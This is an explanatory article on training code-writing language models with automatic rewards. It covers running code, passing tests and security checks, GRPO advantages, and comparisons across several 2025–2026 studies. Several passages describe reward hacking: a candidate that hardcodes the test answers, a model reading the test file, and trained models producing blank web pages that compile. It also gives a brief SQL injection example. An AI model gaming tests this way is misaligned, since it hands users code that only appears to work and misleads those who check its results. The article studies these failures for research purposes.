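# Running, passing tests and being secure as automatic rewards for training language models on code

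## How an automatic check becomes a training signal

Language models learn to write code mainly by imitation. In pre-training, a model processes very large amounts of text and source code and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) well. The trained model can write programs, but pre-training does not distinguish programs that work from programs that only resemble published ones. Human programmers can write better examples or grade the model's attempts, but every example takes more of their time.

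Unlike most other text, code can be checked by another program. A compiler or interpreter shows whether the code runs. A test suite compares its results with the expected ones, and a security tool searches it for known kinds of weakness or attacks it while it runs. Self-training uses such a checker to score code that the model wrote, then trains the model to write more code like the code that scored well. Many papers call the checker a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The reward is a number that represents the checker's result, and training adjusts the model to increase it.

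An automatic check scores programs without a human, so training can go through millions of them. Training makes whatever earns the reward more common, so the method's value depends on how closely "it runs", "it passes the tests" and "the tool found no vulnerability" match what people want from code.

### From a task to an update

A round of training starts with a task, such as a written description of a function. The model writes several complete attempts, called rollouts, which differ because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. The checker examines every rollout and returns a verdict, which a rule turns into a reward. An update then changes the model's parameters so that programs like the well-rewarded ones become more probable. In most current systems, the updated model writes the rollouts for the next round. Groups of eight rollouts per task are common,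 though *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced a now widely used training method, sampled 64 for each question.

Training normally calculates how a slight change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. A compiler message or test result can't be differentiated this way. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) describes the usual solution, the policy gradient, which differentiates the model's probability of writing the program instead of the checker's output. Training can compute that probability exactly. It then multiplies the result by the reward, so a large positive reward makes the program more probable by a large step, and a negative one makes it less probable. Because the reward is only a multiplier, any program that returns a number can serve as a checker.

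Researchers have chosen different reward values. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that generates code, runs it and learns from it in one continuous loop. The system gives 1.0 to a program that passes every test, −0.3 to one that runs but fails a test, and −0.6 to one that crashes. It adds a second reward that rises with the fraction of tests passed, from −0.3 for none to 1.0 for all, so a program that passes two of four tests earns 0.35. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

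### Imitating the successes or weighting every attempt

The simpler form of update fine-tunes the model only on the programs that passed the check, so it learns to imitate its own successes just as it earlier learned to imitate human text. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *PreciseCoder* (2026), a paper on debugging, used it as one of its baselines. For each task, the researchers ranked the model's own passing samples by how precise their edits were and kept the top two, which gave 7,116 training examples for the smaller of two models.

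The other form also uses the rejected programs. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, compares each rollout with the others for the same task. If a group has G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here "mean" is the group's average reward and "std" is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around that average. Suppose the reward is 1 or 0 and the checker accepts three rollouts out of eight. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each accepted program has an advantage of about +1.29 and each rejected one about −0.77. If the checker accepts only one of the eight, each rejected program has an advantage of about −0.38 and the accepted one about +2.65, so training reinforces a success more strongly when successes are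 rarer in the group.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of a rollout, so when one wrong comparison makes a program fail, training lowers the probability of all the program's tokens. Each update is limited in two ways. Clipping stops adjusting a token's probability once it has changed by a set proportion, commonly 20 percent, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy of itself. *DAPO* drops the penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to drift anyway.

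Fine-tuning on accepted outputs and GRPO both multiply the gradient from a program's tokens by a coefficient. Fine-tuning uses 1 for an accepted program and 0 for a rejected one, so it never penalises a wrong program. GRPO uses the advantage, which can be negative, so it can penalise one. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO beat fine-tuning on accepted outputs newly sampled from the current model. But GRPO took its reward from a learned scoring model, while fine-tuning used a rule to accept or reject outputs, so the two methods differed in the source of the reward as well as the coefficient.

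Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran a cleaner comparison of GRPO and fine-tuning on correct answers, using the same prompts and checker for both. The tasks were synthetic puzzles about filtering and counting ranges of whole numbers. GRPO led by 8 to 11 percentage points, while one round of fine-tuning barely moved the model from its starting accuracy of 67 percent. One reason may be that the fine-tuning set included every correct answer, so easy problems dominated it. In one set, only 595 of the 7,961 samples came from hard problems. Resampling from the improving model, three times in all, closed about 30 percent of the gap on one set of prompts. Two 2025 studies that Chaudhry cites, by Xiong and colleagues and by Samineni and colleagues, resampled at every iteration of fine-tuning and found the two methods about equal. Stale samples may therefore explain much of the gap. The gap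 was also measured on only one 4-billion-parameter model and one kind of puzzle, so it is weak evidence about code.

Whichever form wins, both raise the probability of what the checker accepts, including the programs it accepts by mistake.

### Why equal rewards teach nothing

If every rollout in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the mean and every numerator in the GRPO formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero, so the group contributes nothing to the update. This happens whether the model solves the task every time or fails every time, or, in the words of *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), "however many of those rollouts were wrong".

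How often all the rollouts in a group get the same reward depends on how difficult the task is for the model. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) gives the probability as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of solving the task and G is the number of rollouts. The first term is the chance that all of them succeed, and the second is the chance that all fail. With eight rollouts, the probability is under 1 percent at p = 0.5, 43 percent at p = 0.9 and 92 percent at p = 0.99.

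Real task sets contain many very easy and very hard items. Koyluoglu sampled eight answers per task from a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that all eight received the same reward on 51 percent of a set of mathematics problems, and on 68 percent of Python problems where answers were rewarded only for passing all unit tests. This share can also rise as the model improves. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs on problems of mixed difficulty, it rose from under 30 percent in the first 25 steps to between 61 and 70 percent in the last 25.

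*DAPO* deals with this by generating answers to more tasks than it needs, dropping the groups that are all correct or all wrong, and refilling the batch. In a mathematics experiment by Koyluoglu, this method needed about twice as many rollouts as predicting in advance which tasks would give mixed results, and it reached about the same accuracy. Neither method helps with a task the model never solves, because there is no success to reinforce. Consistent with this, the results show that this kind of training mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally. On 100 of the puzzles, Chaudhry's untrained model solved 98 percent when given 64 attempts at each, and no trained version solved more.

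Fine-tuning on accepted outputs is slightly different. It gets no examples from a group in which every output fails, but it still gets examples when every output passes, though only of something the model can already do.

A check that nearly every program passes, or that nearly every program fails, gives GRPO little training signal, because the programs sampled for the same prompt usually get equal rewards. Partial credit, such as the fraction of tests passed, makes equal rewards less common, but it also reinforces some programs that are still wrong.

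### Two senses of "objective"

People often describe such rewards as objective, which can mean that the verdict is reproducible whoever runs the check, or that it matches what people want from the program. An automatic checker makes verdicts reproducible with almost no extra effort, apart from accidents such as a time limit on a busy machine, but it doesn't guarantee that they match what people want.

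*Reinforcing Code Generation* (2025) trains a model to write database queries and bases the reward on the results of executing them. The reward is deterministic, and the paper explicitly assumes that "if the answer is correct, so is the code". But a query can return the right rows for the wrong reason. If the cheap rooms in a database happen to be exactly the ones without balconies, a query for rooms without balconies will correctly answer a question about cheap rooms. It will do so on every run until the data changes, for example when someone adds a cheap room with a balcony.

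One of Chaudhry's control runs rewarded the model for any finished answer in the requested format, right or wrong. That check is perfectly reproducible, and after training, 99 percent of sampled answers were in the requested format. But accuracy fell to 63.7 percent, from 67.3 percent before training. The exact size of the drop means little because this was a single run, but a reward for correctness under the same recipe raised accuracy to 78.7 percent.

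*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker gives. A false accept rewards a program that lacks the wanted property, and a false reject denies reward to a program that has it. The false-accept rate is the share of bad programs that earn the reward, and the false-reject rate is the share of good programs that do not. Both errors can be entirely reproducible. One audit in the survey tested four set-ups of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. One set-up accepted 53.8 percent of them and another accepted 95.2 percent.

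The survey uses the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which can be confusing when applied to code. In the survey, a false positive is an undeserved reward. To a security engineer, it is a false alarm, a warning about code that is safe. When used as a training signal, a false alarm produces a false reject.

Whether a verdict counts as an error also depends on what the designer wanted. Accepting a program that gives right answers but lets an attacker in is correct if the goal was only right answers, but it is a false accept if the goal was code that is safe to put online.

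### What a finite check can establish

Running a program shows what it does on one input under one set of conditions, but correctness and security are claims about all inputs. A function with two 32-bit integer arguments has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years. Text inputs can be almost any length, so there are even more possibilities. A function that reads a database also depends on the database's contents at the time.

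A failed test proves that the program has a defect, provided the test itself is correct, and a successful attack proves that it has a vulnerability. But passed tests and failed attacks show only that the program handles the inputs tested and resists the attacks tried.

An analyser that reads code instead of running it can reason about many inputs at once. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, limits what such an analyser can determine. The theorem covers any property of what programs do, rather than how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has such a property.

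No program can correctly decide, for every function, whether it is vulnerable. A detector that could do this would also be able to tell whether any program X ever finishes. It would only need to check a function that runs X and then makes an exploitable database query. That function is vulnerable exactly when X finishes, because otherwise the query never runs. Deciding whether any given program finishes is the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed no program can solve.

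The theorem doesn't rule out every automatic check. A parser can always determine whether a file contains a syntax error, because that depends only on the file's text. An analyser can also be right about many particular programs, and some programming languages rule out whole classes of bug by restricting what a programmer may write. But a general analyser that always gives an answer must be wrong about some programs. It can miss real defects or raise alarms about sound code, and its builders have to decide which error is worse. Practical tools usually make both. When the analyser's output is used as a reward, missed defects become false accepts and false alarms become false rejects. An analyser may also return "don't know", but training needs a number, so somebody has to decide whether that result earns the reward.

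### Six candidates for one task

For example, a model might write six candidates for a function that takes a lowest and a highest price and returns the hotel rooms in that range, both limits included, from an SQL database. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. A visitor types the two prices into a web form, and the function receives them as text. The test database holds rooms at 80, 120, 200 and 350 euros, and four tests ask for the ranges 100–150, 90–300, 80–150 and 150–200.

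Candidate A is an empty function. It takes the two prices and returns nothing.

Candidate B builds its query by pasting the visitor's text into it. Given a price range of 100 to 200, it returns the right rooms. But if the visitor enters `200 OR 1=1` as the highest price, an attack called SQL injection, the database treats the extra words as part of the command and returns every room. A longer insertion could expose other tables, such as the guests' addresses.

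Candidate C removes the vulnerability by sending the prices to the database as parameters, separately from the query, so the database treats them as values whatever they contain. But C leaves out rooms priced exactly at either limit, so it passes the tests for 100–150 and 90–300 and fails the other two.

Candidate D contains no query. It holds a table of the four test ranges with their expected answers and returns an empty list for any other range. A model can write code like this if the task description shows the tests or if the model can open the file that contains them.

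Candidate E uses parameters and the right condition, and candidate F has a syntax error.

| Candidate | Runs | Passes all four tests | Passes the security check | Passes all three | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: empty function | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| B: right answers, open to injection | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| C: safe query, wrong condition | yes | no | yes | no | no |
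| D: table of stored answers | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| E: right condition, safe query | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| F: syntax error | no | no | no (analysis impossible) | no | no |

A hotel needs code that meets the condition in the last column, and only E does. By that standard, a reward for running falsely accepts the other four. The tests still accept B and D. They accept B because none of them enters hostile text into the form. The security check rejects B but accepts A, C and D, since a function that does nothing has no vulnerability either. The table also assumes that each check works without error. A test that compared the rooms in a fixed order could falsely reject E, because SQL guarantees no particular order unless the query specifies one.

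Only D and E pass all three checks, and they get the same reward. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that under GRPO, all accepted rollouts in a group share one advantage and all rejected ones share another, so the training objective does not depend on how the model divides its probability among the accepted ones. With the tests as the only reward, B, D and E all get the same advantage. With all three checks, the update does not favour E over D, and if the model happens to write D more often, D gets more of the reinforcement. Sampling more rollouts would not change this. Separating D from E requires a check that gives them different results. A fifth test would do this if it used any price range that contains a room and is missing from D's table.

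## Code that runs

Of the six hotel functions, five run but only one is correct. Running is still tempting to reward because it can be checked without a correct answer to compare against or tests that someone has to write. But "it runs" can mean at least four things: the code parses, it compiles or passes a type check, it finishes without an error inside a time limit, or it produces some output. Papers also use the terms loosely. For example, an "execution" reward often means a reward for passing tests.

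### What each check catches

A parser reads a program and either builds a tree of its statements and expressions or reports that the text breaks the language's grammar. In Python this takes one call to a standard function, and the program never runs, so the check needs no protected environment. It catches a missing bracket or an unclosed string, such as the error in candidate F, but misses nearly all other errors. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, only 6 percent of the compile errors models made in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types, were syntax errors. The other 94 percent came from failed type checks, for example when a program passed a number to a function that accepts only text.

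A compiler or type checker finds many of those faults. It checks that the program declares every name it uses, that each call fits the function it calls, and that the imported libraries exist. If one of those libraries is missing from the training machine, the checker rejects good code. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) sorted 86,726 failed programs that seven models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust, and found that 52,669 did not compile. In C++, 57 percent of the compile errors were missing imports, which usually take one added line to fix. In Java and Rust, the most common errors were type mismatches, at 43 percent in each. Another 17 percent of the Rust errors broke that language's rules about which part of a program owns a piece of memory. C has no such rules, so compiling rules out more faults in a Rust program than in a C program.

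Successful compilation is only weak evidence that a program is correct. Mündler and colleagues tested this without training, by blocking each token that would have made a type error unavoidable. Compile errors fell by more than half, but the number of correct programs rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent when models wrote new code or translated it. At that rate, a model that solved 60 problems out of 100 would solve 62 or 63.

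To find out whether a program finishes, the checker has to run it on some input, with a time limit, in a sandbox that keeps it from damaging the machine. This is slower, but it catches faults that appear only when the program runs, such as reading past the end of a list, dividing by zero or a function calling itself endlessly. In interpreted languages such as Python, it also catches faults that a compiler would have reported earlier. Nogueira and colleagues give the example of an undeclared variable, which is a compile error in C but a runtime error in an interpreted language. Python raises the error only when it reaches that line, so a file that defines a function but never calls it will run without an error, even if the function would fail when called.

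Whether a program passes this check depends on the inputs it is run on, though nobody has to supply the expected outputs. Some systems instead run code to obtain the expected outputs for tasks that a model made up. The time limit rejects slow but correct programs along with endless loops. In C, reading past the end of an array may crash the program or return whatever is in memory without an error, so a faulty program can pass.

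The last check is whether a program that is supposed to print an answer prints anything. This requires no extra work once the program has run. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found it surprisingly useful on competition problems, where about 25 percent of failures produced no output. A typical failure read a number, doubled it and never printed the result. About 5 percent of failures were crashes and 8 percent were timeouts. About 60 percent printed the wrong output, which none of the four checks can detect.

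Even in specialised systems, there is still a large gap between code that runs and code that is right. In *AutoDecompiler*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to recover source code from compiled programs. Output from their 6.7-billion-parameter model recompiled 91 percent of the time but behaved like the original only 73 percent of the time. In one example, a language model's first attempt was readable and compiled, but it returned 3, 7, 9 where the original returned 3, 5, 7.

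### When tests give no signal

The main argument for rewarding any of these checks is that a weak model almost never passes the tests on hard problems. Among the models Sijwali and Saha tested, StarCoder2-7B wrote programs that parsed on 20.2 percent of the problems and passed every test on 1.3 percent. If all problems were equally hard for the model and GRPO sampled eight rollouts for each, a reward for passing every test would give all eight the same reward in 90 percent of groups, compared with 16 percent for a parsing reward.

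This advantage shrinks quickly as the model improves. DeepSeek-6.7B parsed on 83.4 percent of the problems and passed all tests on 14.3 percent. The same calculation gives 29 percent of groups with equal rewards for the tests and 23 percent for the parser, which is hardly a difference. (Real problems vary in difficulty, so all four figures would be higher in practice.)

It is also unclear how much rewarding code for running helps a model write correct programs. *RLPF* (Jing, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write fast programs, starting from a model that was correct on 11.1 percent of the test tasks. The reward gave partial credit for compiling and running, and more for speed once a program was correct. It raised the share of correct programs to 54.6 percent, compared with 39.5 percent when the partial credit was removed. But a reward only for passing the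 tests reached 50.0 percent. Each version was trained only once, so the 15-point drop may be partly due to luck or to how the remaining parts of the reward worked together. The starting model also wrote correct programs often enough for tests alone to provide some signal. At 11 percent, if all tasks were equally hard, about six groups in ten would contain at least one correct program.

### Five rewards on four models

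Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, made the broadest direct comparison of cheap checks with tests. They trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on the 1,438 problems in the hard part of AceCode-87k, a collection of programming problems with unit tests. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder are autoregressive models, which write from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over a fixed number of passes. Each run used one of five rewards:

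- **Format:** whether the training program can extract any code from the model's answer.
- **Syntax:** whether Python's parser accepts the code.
- **Static checking:** the score from Pylint, a static analyser for Python, divided by 10. Pylint examines only code that parses.
- **Similarity:** how closely the code's tokens and syntax tree match those of a reference solution.
- **Execution:** the fraction of the problem's tests that the code passes.

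"Execution" here means passing tests, and none of the five rewards gives a program credit just for finishing without an error. The appendix defines static checking more broadly than the name suggests. Pylint looks for likely defects such as undefined names and unreachable code, but its score also covers unused imports, naming conventions and restructuring suggestions. An undefined name that would crash the program lowers the score without necessarily bringing it to zero, and a short, tidy function that returns the wrong answer can score very well.

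After training, the researchers tested the models on five benchmarks: HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short Python problems; versions of both with extra tests; and LiveCodeBench, which has newer and more varied problems. In the table, the first number is the share of HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt, and the second is the plain average over all five benchmarks.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
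|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.884 / 0.711 | 0.848 / 0.707 | 0.652 / 0.539 | 0.701 / 0.588 |
| Format | 0.884 / 0.704 | 0.841 / 0.705 | 0.622 / 0.523 | 0.640 / 0.566 |
| Syntax | 0.896 / 0.714 | 0.841 / 0.705 | 0.494 / 0.450 | 0.665 / 0.586 |
| Similarity | 0.866 / 0.699 | 0.841 / 0.711 | 0.689 / 0.532 | 0.640 / 0.573 |
| Static checking | 0.854 / 0.700 | 0.854 / 0.712 | 0.677 / 0.555 | 0.738 / 0.614 |
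| Execution (tests) | 0.915 / 0.726 | 0.848 / 0.711 | 0.591 / 0.522 | 0.683 / 0.594 |

Execution was the best reward for Qwen2.5-Coder, raising its HumanEval score from 0.884 to 0.915. Static checking had the highest average for the other three models, though for Seed-Coder it led similarity and execution by only about 0.001. The format reward lowered every model's average. Similarity had mixed effects, giving DiffuCoder its best HumanEval score but nearly halving its LiveCodeBench score, from 0.134 to 0.071.

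The syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 0.652 to 0.494, the largest change in the table, and lowered its scores on all the other benchmarks too. The two autoregressive models' scores barely changed under the same reward. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that an autoregressive model can respond to a reward by writing longer or shorter answers, while a diffusion model with a fixed number of passes has to change its choice of tokens. They did not test this hypothesis.

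The researchers then combined rewards by adding them, for Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder only. The sum of all five brought Qwen2.5-Coder to 0.909 on HumanEval, slightly below its score with the execution reward alone. Every sum lowered DiffuCoder's score from the 0.652 it had before training. Format plus execution gave 0.476, and all five gave 0.585.

Introducing the rewards in stages worked better. The model trained on format until its recent performance crossed a threshold, then on syntax, then in some runs on static checking, and finally on execution. With the higher of two thresholds and all four stages, DiffuCoder reached 0.646 on HumanEval and slightly exceeded its starting point on MBPP and LiveCodeBench. So for this model, staging mostly avoided the harm that adding the rewards had done. Qwen2.5-Coder's staged runs ended between 0.884 and 0.902, again below the 0.915 it reached with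 tests alone.

### Whether the results favour static checking

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that static checking is a strong alternative to tests and the more reliable default. The scores only partly support this, because many of the differences are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the rise from 0.884 to 0.915 means five more problems solved. At best, the trained model gained five problems and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would still go the same way one time in 16, and any losses would make the evidence weaker. On Seed-Coder, static checking beat execution by one problem on HumanEval and lost by one on the version with extra tests.

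Randomness in training can also change the scores, but every run used the same random seed, so the study cannot show by how much. The extra runs on easier problems give some idea. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 0.915 on HumanEval with the format reward alone and with the syntax reward alone, matching the best result from tests, while the execution reward gave 0.902. The format reward checks only whether code can be extracted from the response, not whether it is correct. Since it can still match the best result from tests, a gain of this size is poor evidence that a model learns more about programming from one reward than from another.

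Some of the findings have stronger support. DiffuCoder solved 26 fewer problems after training with the syntax reward, and it also ended below its starting score when it trained on the easy and medium problems. Static checking beat execution for DiffuCoder at all three levels of difficulty on HumanEval, but the reverse was true on MBPP with the extra tests, so the better reward for this model depends on the benchmark.

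The argument that static checking saves time has a similar problem. Compared with the format and syntax rewards, running tests multiplied the training time of the autoregressive models by 2.06 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.93 for Seed-Coder, while Pylint added little. Static checking did best on the diffusion models, but these are slow to sample from anyway, and the choice of reward changed their training time by less than 10 percent. Of the autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-Coder did clearly better with tests, and only Seed-Coder got about the same scores from static checking in half the training time. A lint score is therefore worth trying when tests are missing or slow, but it isn't a better default than tests.

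### Web pages that compile and show nothing

A reward for running can also produce programs that run but are useless. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. Their checker translated each app into a web page and opened it in a browser, counting a failure at either step as a failure to compile. In one experiment, the reward came only from the compiler and ESLint, a static analyser for JavaScript.

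The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74 percent on prompts the model had not trained on, but their quality, which a vision-language model judged from screenshots, stagnated. The model had learned to write a minimal skeleton that passed both tools' checks and rendered as a blank page. The paper does not count how many of the 74 percent were blank, but it prints a typical one. Asked for a crop rotation planner, the model wrote a heading and two labelled input boxes, left two strings unclosed, and then repeated meaningless words. The bundler, the tool that assembles the page, still accepted it, so compiling means only that a particular tool found no error.

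The form of the reward probably encouraged this. ESLint could only deduct points, 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning. A program with less in it had fewer places to lose points, and the reward gave no credit for including the features the user had asked for. The problem went away when the reward also included a grade from a language model that read the source code and judged whether it did the task. The same base model's code also compiled more often with this grade in the reward than without it, at over 90 percent, though these were again single runs.

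More training on the same reward would not have fixed the blank pages. If a working planner and an empty page both pass the compiler and the linter, they earn the same reward, so GRPO does not favor the planner. The reward for running also provides less signal as more programs run. With a yes-or-no reward, eight rollouts per group and equally hard tasks, all the rollouts earn the same reward in about 9 percent of groups when 74 percent of programs run, and in 66 percent of groups when 95 percent do. Once every program runs, the model learns nothing more from the reward, however bad the programs are. Fine-tuning on the programs that run would continue to change the model, but it would train the model on the blank pages as well as the good ones.

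If all eight rollouts earn the point for running, that reward no longer affects the update, even when a second reward is added, because it raises each rollout's score and the average by the same amount. A graded score such as Pylint's takes longer to become the same for every rollout. In the experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, the format reward levelled off soonest, while static checking stayed well below its maximum for every model. Static checking could therefore keep distinguishing between programs, but once the real errors are gone, the remaining differences may be largely style. The researchers recommend monitoring how much rewards vary during training, because some diffusion runs used their whole computing budget while learning almost nothing.

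### Feedback on single lines and edits

A compiler usually reports which line caused an error and why, but a single reward for the whole program discards that information. Under ordinary GRPO, one undeclared variable counts against all the correct lines around it.

Yang and colleagues use line numbers from the compiler and ESLint to lower the reward for tokens on flagged lines, and to lower it less for tokens up to three lines away. By training step 40, over 80 percent of the apps compiled, whereas ordinary GRPO came near that level only around step 90. The language-model judge also flagged bad lines in this comparison, so we can't tell how much of the speedup came from the compiler.

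For an agent that changes an existing project in many steps, the natural unit is the edit. Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback*, proposes a reward for each one. A language server is the program that tells a code editor where a function is defined, where else the project uses it and which lines contain errors. Zhang's system queries it after every step and calculates

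reward = w_D × (fall in D) + w_S × (rise in S) + w_A × (rise in A) − w_E × E

D is the number of errors and warnings in the part of the project being examined. S and A are both between 0 and 1. S measures whether the tool's safety checks show that the edit is ready to apply, and A measures how confidently the tool has identified the piece of code that the agent wants to change. E is 1 if the tool reports a failure, such as an edit that conflicts with the current files, and 0 otherwise. The four w's are weights, which Zhang sets to 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 in the examples.

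In one case, an agent renames a function. Errors and warnings fall from 5 to 2, S rises from 0 to 1 and A rises from 0.70 to 0.94. The reward is 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 1.924. In another case, nothing improves and the edit conflicts with the files, so the reward is −0.5.

Each step is rewarded only for the change it makes, so the rewards add up to the difference between the first state and the last. An agent that introduces three errors and then fixes them gains nothing by doing so. Zhang takes this design from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. They proved that intermediate rewards of this form do not change which strategy is best overall. Zhang notes that this guarantee does not cover the penalty for tool failures.

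The guarantee also assumes a main reward for completing the task, which Zhang intends the step rewards to supplement. On their own, the step rewards would have the same weakness as the web-app reward, because an agent can remove errors by deleting the code that contains them, as long as nothing else in the project depends on that code. Zhang's paper gives the formula, the software and worked examples, but it does not train a model, so it does not test whether agents learn faster from this feedback.

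## Code that passes a test suite

Checking that code runs can't catch a program that prints the wrong answer. To catch one, someone has to supply the right answers as tests, each of which pairs an input with the output a correct program should give. The checker runs the model's program on the input, compares the two outputs and records a pass or a failure.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements a minimal version of this reward in about twenty lines of Python. The code saves the model's program in one file and the tests in another, then runs the tests with a three-second limit. It returns 1 if every test passes and 0 if any test fails or the time runs out. A real training system would also need a sandbox.

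### Two of four tests

A program that passes only some of its tests can earn either of two rewards:

pass-rate reward = tests passed / total number of tests

all-or-nothing reward = 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0

Candidate C, the hotel function that leaves out rooms priced exactly at a limit, passes two of its four tests. It earns 0.5 under the first rule and 0 under the second. Under GRPO, the effect on C also depends on the other programs in its group. If the six hotel candidates form one group, the numbers are:

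| Candidates | Tests passed | Pass rate: reward, advantage | All-or-nothing: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 0 of 4 | 0, −1.30 | 0, −1.00 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.5, −0.19 | 0, −1.00 |
| B, D and E | 4 of 4 | 1, +0.93 | 1, +1.00 |

The all-or-nothing reward penalises C, which has one wrong condition, as heavily as F, which doesn't parse. The pass-rate reward gives C almost no penalty.

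On a harder task, C might be the best of eight rollouts, with the other seven passing no tests. The all-or-nothing reward is 0 for all eight, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the pass-rate reward, the mean is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.165 and C's advantage is +2.65. A fully correct program would get the same advantage if it were the only success among eight, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the fact that C earned only half the reward. Training therefore reinforces C, including its wrong condition, as strongly as it would reinforce the correct program.

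### Whether partial credit helps

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the all-or-nothing reward with the pass-rate reward, holding everything else constant. They trained three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on 3,521 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested them on 403 others. In one comparison, they replaced GRPO with RLOO, a similar method that compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved with each reward, all-or-nothing first.

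| Model and method | First attempt | At least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 / 40.9 | 57.6 / 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 / 40.8 | 58.8 / 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 / 44.2 | 59.1 / 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 / 22.8 | 30.5 / 28.8 |

With GRPO, the first model initially learned faster from the pass rate than from the all-or-nothing reward, but the lead disappeared. The early lead was smaller with RLOO, which would make sense if it came partly from the division that gave C its +2.65. Models trained on the pass rate did worse over 16 attempts in all four comparisons, though each gap was only seven to nine problems. Giving harder tests more weight didn't help, and neither did starting with the pass rate and switching to all-or-nothing after a third of the training.

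The pass rate gave more programs distinct rewards, so a lack of signal can't explain the result. Li and colleagues took 392 tasks where no rollout passed every test, made one small update to the model using the pass-rate rewards, and found that the probability of a known correct solution barely changed. They then had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the failed programs into near misses, which needed a small fix, and programs that took an unhelpful approach, such as one that was far too slow. Both kinds occurred in 318 tasks, and in 116 of those the best unhelpful program passed more tests than the best near miss.

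One task asked for a grid in which every cell holds the product of all the other cells, modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into one enormous number, divided it by each cell, and passed 84 percent of the tests before it ran out of time. It got a larger advantage than a program with a workable method but a logic error. Some of DeepSeek-R1's labels may be wrong, but the measured updates don't depend on them. On problems like these, partial credit seems useful mainly for speeding up the start of training.

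### Tests that must change and tests that must not

Much of the recent training uses whole projects instead of single functions. The model gets a software repository and a description of a problem, often one that a user reported on GitHub, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the files). The tests usually come from the developers' fix. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass after the patch, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and must keep passing, so they check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. If the hotel's repository contained candidate C, the tests for 80–150 and 150–200 would be fail-to-pass and the other two would be pass-to-pass.

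On repository tasks, a pass-rate reward can also favor leaving the code unchanged, because most of the tests already pass. Suppose a task has 98 pass-to-pass tests and two fail-to-pass tests. A patch that changes nothing scores 0.98, while a patch that fixes the problem but breaks three pass-to-pass tests scores 0.97.

In *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model's performance collapsed early in training with the raw pass rate as its reward. Among patches that changed any test result, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. Patches that left the pass rate unchanged received 58.3 percent of the positive advantages.

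Their alternative weights the tests according to the current rollouts. It groups tests that exactly the same patches pass, and it groups patches with identical results. Each test group's weight is proportional to the share of patch groups that fail it. The hotel candidates form three groups: A and F fail everything, C passes two tests, and B, D and E pass all four. One group fails the two easier tests and two groups fail the two harder ones, so the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and C's reward falls from 1/2 to 1/3. A test that every patch passes has zero weight until some patch breaks it, which removes the advantage of doing nothing.

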